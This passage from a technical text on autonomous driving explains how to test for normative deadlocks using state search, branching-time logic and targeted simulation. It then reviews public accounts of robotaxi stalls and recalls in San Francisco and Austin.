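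## Testing for deadlock, and what robotaxi stalls show

Testing the parts of a system separately can't show whether the whole system will get stuck. The car near the private road shuttled back and forth forever even though its filter worked correctly and its policy had learned its task well. Tests therefore have to cover the norms, the agent and the other vehicles together.

### Searching for states with no way out

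The search for normative deadlocks needs a model of the road and a program that can judge actions:

1. List every situation in which a trip can start.
2. For each situation on the list, work out which available actions break a norm.
3. Combine every lawful action with every move that other road users might make, and add the resulting situations to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new situations appear.

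Any listed situation without a lawful action is a normative deadlock that a law-abiding agent can reach. The program should print the route that led there. If the route passed a junction with a lawful alternative, as in the one-way street example, the planner has to learn to take that alternative. If no earlier choice would have helped, as in the example of the ambulance and the cyclist, a lawyer should look for a missing exception. The program should also flag situations in which two unranked rules cancel each other.

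Vehicles can also get stuck without breaking any norm. To find these cases, the tester needs joint states, which record the positions of all the vehicles and anything else that affects their next moves, such as waiting times. From every joint state that the traffic can reach, each vehicle should still have a lawful way to its goal. Computation tree logic can express this. It is a branching-time logic, which means that its formulas describe the whole tree of possible futures instead of a single course of events. If the model contains only lawful moves, the requirement for vehicle i is

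AG EF arrivedᵢ

G and F mean "always" and "eventually", as in linear temporal logic. A means "in every possible future", and E means "in at least one". So from any state the traffic can reach, at least one lawful continuation takes vehicle i to its goal. If the formula holds for every vehicle, and vehicles leave the road when they arrive, then at least one continuation lets them all arrive, one after another.

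The formula AG ¬violation means that no violation ever occurs, and it can hold when AG EF arrived does not. Under the strict rule of priority to the right, four cars at an unsigned crossing have only one lawful continuation, in which they all wait forever. AG ¬violation holds because waiting breaks no rule, but AG EF arrived is false for all four cars because none of them ever arrives.

A program checks the formula by working backwards. It marks the states in which vehicle i has arrived, then marks every state with a lawful move into a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Any reachable state left unmarked is a fault. A single junction is small enough for a program to try every starting arrangement. If each of the four approaches is empty or has one car going left, right or straight on, there are 4⁴ = 256 arrangements.

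Even when a lawful way to the goal exists, the vehicle may never take it, so the tester should repeat the check with only the moves that the finished agent would make. The hypothetical private-road example shows why all three checks are necessary.

| Road from S to b | Waiting allowed | State with no lawful action | Goal always lawfully reachable | Car with the filtered policy arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
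| two-way | no | none | yes | no, it shuttles |
| two-way | yes | none | yes | no, it stands still |
| one-way | no | b | no | yes, by trespassing |
| one-way | yes | none | no | no, it stands still |

With other road users in the model, even the repeated check can be too lenient. A car on a side road passes if the main road clears in at least one possible future, even though in practice the car might wait forever. The stricter formula AF arrivedᵢ requires the car to arrive in every possible future. The tester then has to exclude futures in which no car could arrive, such as one where a traffic light stays red forever.

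### Simulating rare situations

These checks are only as good as the model, which usually leaves out sensor errors and late messages. A simulation can include them, but random traffic is a poor way to find a traffic deadlock. In the lighter traffic of the earlier example, only one case in 625 has cars on all four approaches, so 1,000 random cases will miss this situation about one time in five. It is more efficient to start the simulation in the awkward situations:

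- Cars reach all four approaches at the same moment, then again with small differences in arrival time and small errors in position.
- A queue blocks an exit while cars are inside the crossing.
- Two vehicles meet between rows of parked cars, with and without others behind them.
- One driver ignores the tie-breaking rule.
- Every traffic light in a district fails at once.

Each test run needs a time limit and a definition of a stall, which should also cover livelocks. For example, a vehicle could count as stalled if it gets no closer to its goal for two minutes, not counting time at red lights or on necessary detours.

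### Measures that belong together

A car that stays parked where parking is allowed breaks no norms, however many times it is tested. A test that reports only violations therefore gives it the same perfect score as a faultless driver. At a minimum, a tester should report four measures: violations, the share of trips completed, the delay compared with the fastest lawful trip, and the share of runs that end in a stall. The following figures are invented.

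| System | Violations per 100 trips | Trips completed | Average delay of completed trips | Runs that end in a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered policy | 0 | 80% | 1 minute | 18% |
| Norm-trained policy | 3 | 96% | 4 minutes | 1% |
| Policy without norms | 60 | 98% | 2 minutes | 2% |

The filtered policy has the fewest violations and the shortest average delay, the norm-trained policy has the fewest stalls, and the policy without norms completes the most trips. The filtered policy's average delay is short because its hardest trips never end, and the average leaves out unfinished trips. If every unfinished trip counts as a delay of 60 minutes, the averages become 12.8 minutes for the filtered policy, 6.2 for the norm-trained policy and 3.2 for the policy without norms, which moves the filtered policy from first place to last on delay.

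The same problem appeared in Neufeld and van Berkel's taxi experiment, where two kinds of violation disappeared but deliveries fell from 98% to 55%. A tester should also list violations by norm and separate those the agent could have avoided from those it could not. A single total, such as the expected non-compliance count, does not show these differences.

When a run goes wrong, the visible symptom suggests where to look first.

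| Symptom | Likely causes | How to check in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttling | Q-values that still rely on a forbidden route; two vehicles that keep backing away from each other | Remove the other vehicles. If the shuttling continues, open the forbidden route and see whether it stops. |
| Waiting with a clear road | the filter has removed the preferred move and waiting ranks next; a false detection; a request to a human that nobody has answered | Print the lawful actions, their Q-values, the detected objects and any open requests. |
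| Mutual waiting | a priority cycle; gridlock; collision constraints that cancel the pull towards the goal | Draw an arrow from each vehicle to whatever it is waiting for, then remove one vehicle. |
| Late U-turn | the route planner received the norm too late; the planning horizon is too short | Supply the norm at the start of the trip, then lengthen the horizon. |

The last column requires access to the software, and outsiders trying to explain a stalled robotaxi have only videos, company statements and regulators' filings. These sources show that robotaxis stall on real roads, but not that a supervisor separate from the policy caused any of the stalls.

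### Three Waymo cars on a dead-end street

On 6 December 2025, three driverless Waymo cars blocked a residential street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video in which two of the cars seem to have hit each other and a third, coming from the other direction, has stopped. In a statement quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, Waymo said that two unoccupied cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn, and that its staff had driven them back to the depot manually.

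The stall may have been simpler than the mutual waiting it resembles. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* reports that a Waymo brings itself to a controlled stop when it detects abnormal force, and that remote staff can advise the car but can't steer it. If that happened here, the two damaged or possibly damaged cars were waiting for people, and the third was waiting for those two. This would not be a traffic deadlock, because there was no circle of cars waiting for one another. The public accounts don't explain why the cars touched or whether either had tried to give way.

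### The San Francisco blackout

Two weeks later, on 20 December, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up.

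Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself; in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car. Requests began to rise well above normal levels at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at 5:55. Waymo notes that the total also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

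*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency says its count is too low because staff prioritized running the service over filing reports.

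The symptom here is that cars wait even though the road is clear, at least those held at dark traffic signals by an unanswered request. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people each answer a request in 30 seconds, so together they handle 1,200 an hour. If 1,500 requests arrive each hour, 300 are unanswered after the first hour, and the next car waits 15 minutes. German law creates a similar dependence on people by requiring a human to approve any manoeuvre that breaks traffic rules.

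Checking the reachability formula would not have revealed this fault. As long as every request eventually gets an answer, every car can still reach its goal, so AG EF arrived is true. A test would reveal the fault only if it measured the delay when the whole fleet needs help at the same time.

The explanation comes from Waymo, and outsiders can't check all of it. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* initially suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith added that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have managed its queue of requests badly. Smith also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. They may therefore have been gridlocked, in which case staff would have had to free certain cars first.

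Data on where each car stopped and for how long could help separate these causes, but the city did not get them because Waymo claimed they were confidential. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that, at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had per remote operator. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate vehicle.

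According to Waymo's filing, an alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. California has since given its regulator the power to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it, under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

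### Three makes of robotaxi in Austin

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed three robotaxis, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and an Amazon Zoox, blocking one another. Herger (2026) posted the video in *First Robotaxi Triell* without giving a cause. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that the cars met on a narrow street with parked vehicles on both sides. According to the person who filmed them, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed and advanced without clearing the way.

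This resembles mutual waiting combined with shuttling, but the evidence is limited. Both accounts rely on the video, and neither includes a statement from any of the companies. They don't establish how the encounter ended, whether a human intervened, or whether the Cybercab had enough room behind it to let the others through. 快科技 blames the lack of communication between cars of different makes, which is plausible, but a video can't show which rules the cars were applying.

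A few days later, another Cybercab got stuck in the city. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane, leaving the Cybercab between two Waymos. A driving error seems to have started this blockage, so it isn't an example of law-abiding cars blocking one another.

### Recalls over cars that moved when they should have waited

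On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, says the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before the officer was temporarily obstructed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

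This is the opposite of a stall, so none of the four symptoms fits. One possible explanation is that the duty to stay put lapsed when the car lost sight of the officer, much as a missing reading made the right turn "safe" in the junction example. The public descriptions don't confirm this. A drafter could make the duty last by writing it with the "until" operator:

G(signalled to stop → (¬proceed U waved on))

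But if the officer walks away without waving the car on, a car that follows this rule waits forever. (Strictly, the formula also requires that the officer eventually wave, which the car can't ensure.) The rule needs another condition that ends the wait, such as the officer clearly leaving. A tester should simulate both an officer who leaves and one who disappears behind a truck.

An earlier recall gives a rare public view of how a robotaxi's software ranked two norms. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, concerns 3,067 Waymo vehicles. Some had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then driven on too early. The software had a feature to keep cars from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. When the software detected that the car might be in the way, it prioritized moving off over staying stopped. Police issued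 12 citations, and no collisions occurred.

The feature already existed, but the fault appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, causing it to wrongly identify the car as being in the way. Engineers should rerun the tests of the norms after any change to prediction or perception, even if the rules haven't changed. The filing doesn't show whether the ranking was part of the planner or of a separate module.

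Waymo had installed a fix by 17 November 2025, but its robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations had come after it.

Other filings reveal less about the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that Waymo cars could enter freeway construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both. The first would be a fault in the ranking and the second a fault in the labels, but outsiders can't tell from the filing which one needs fixing.
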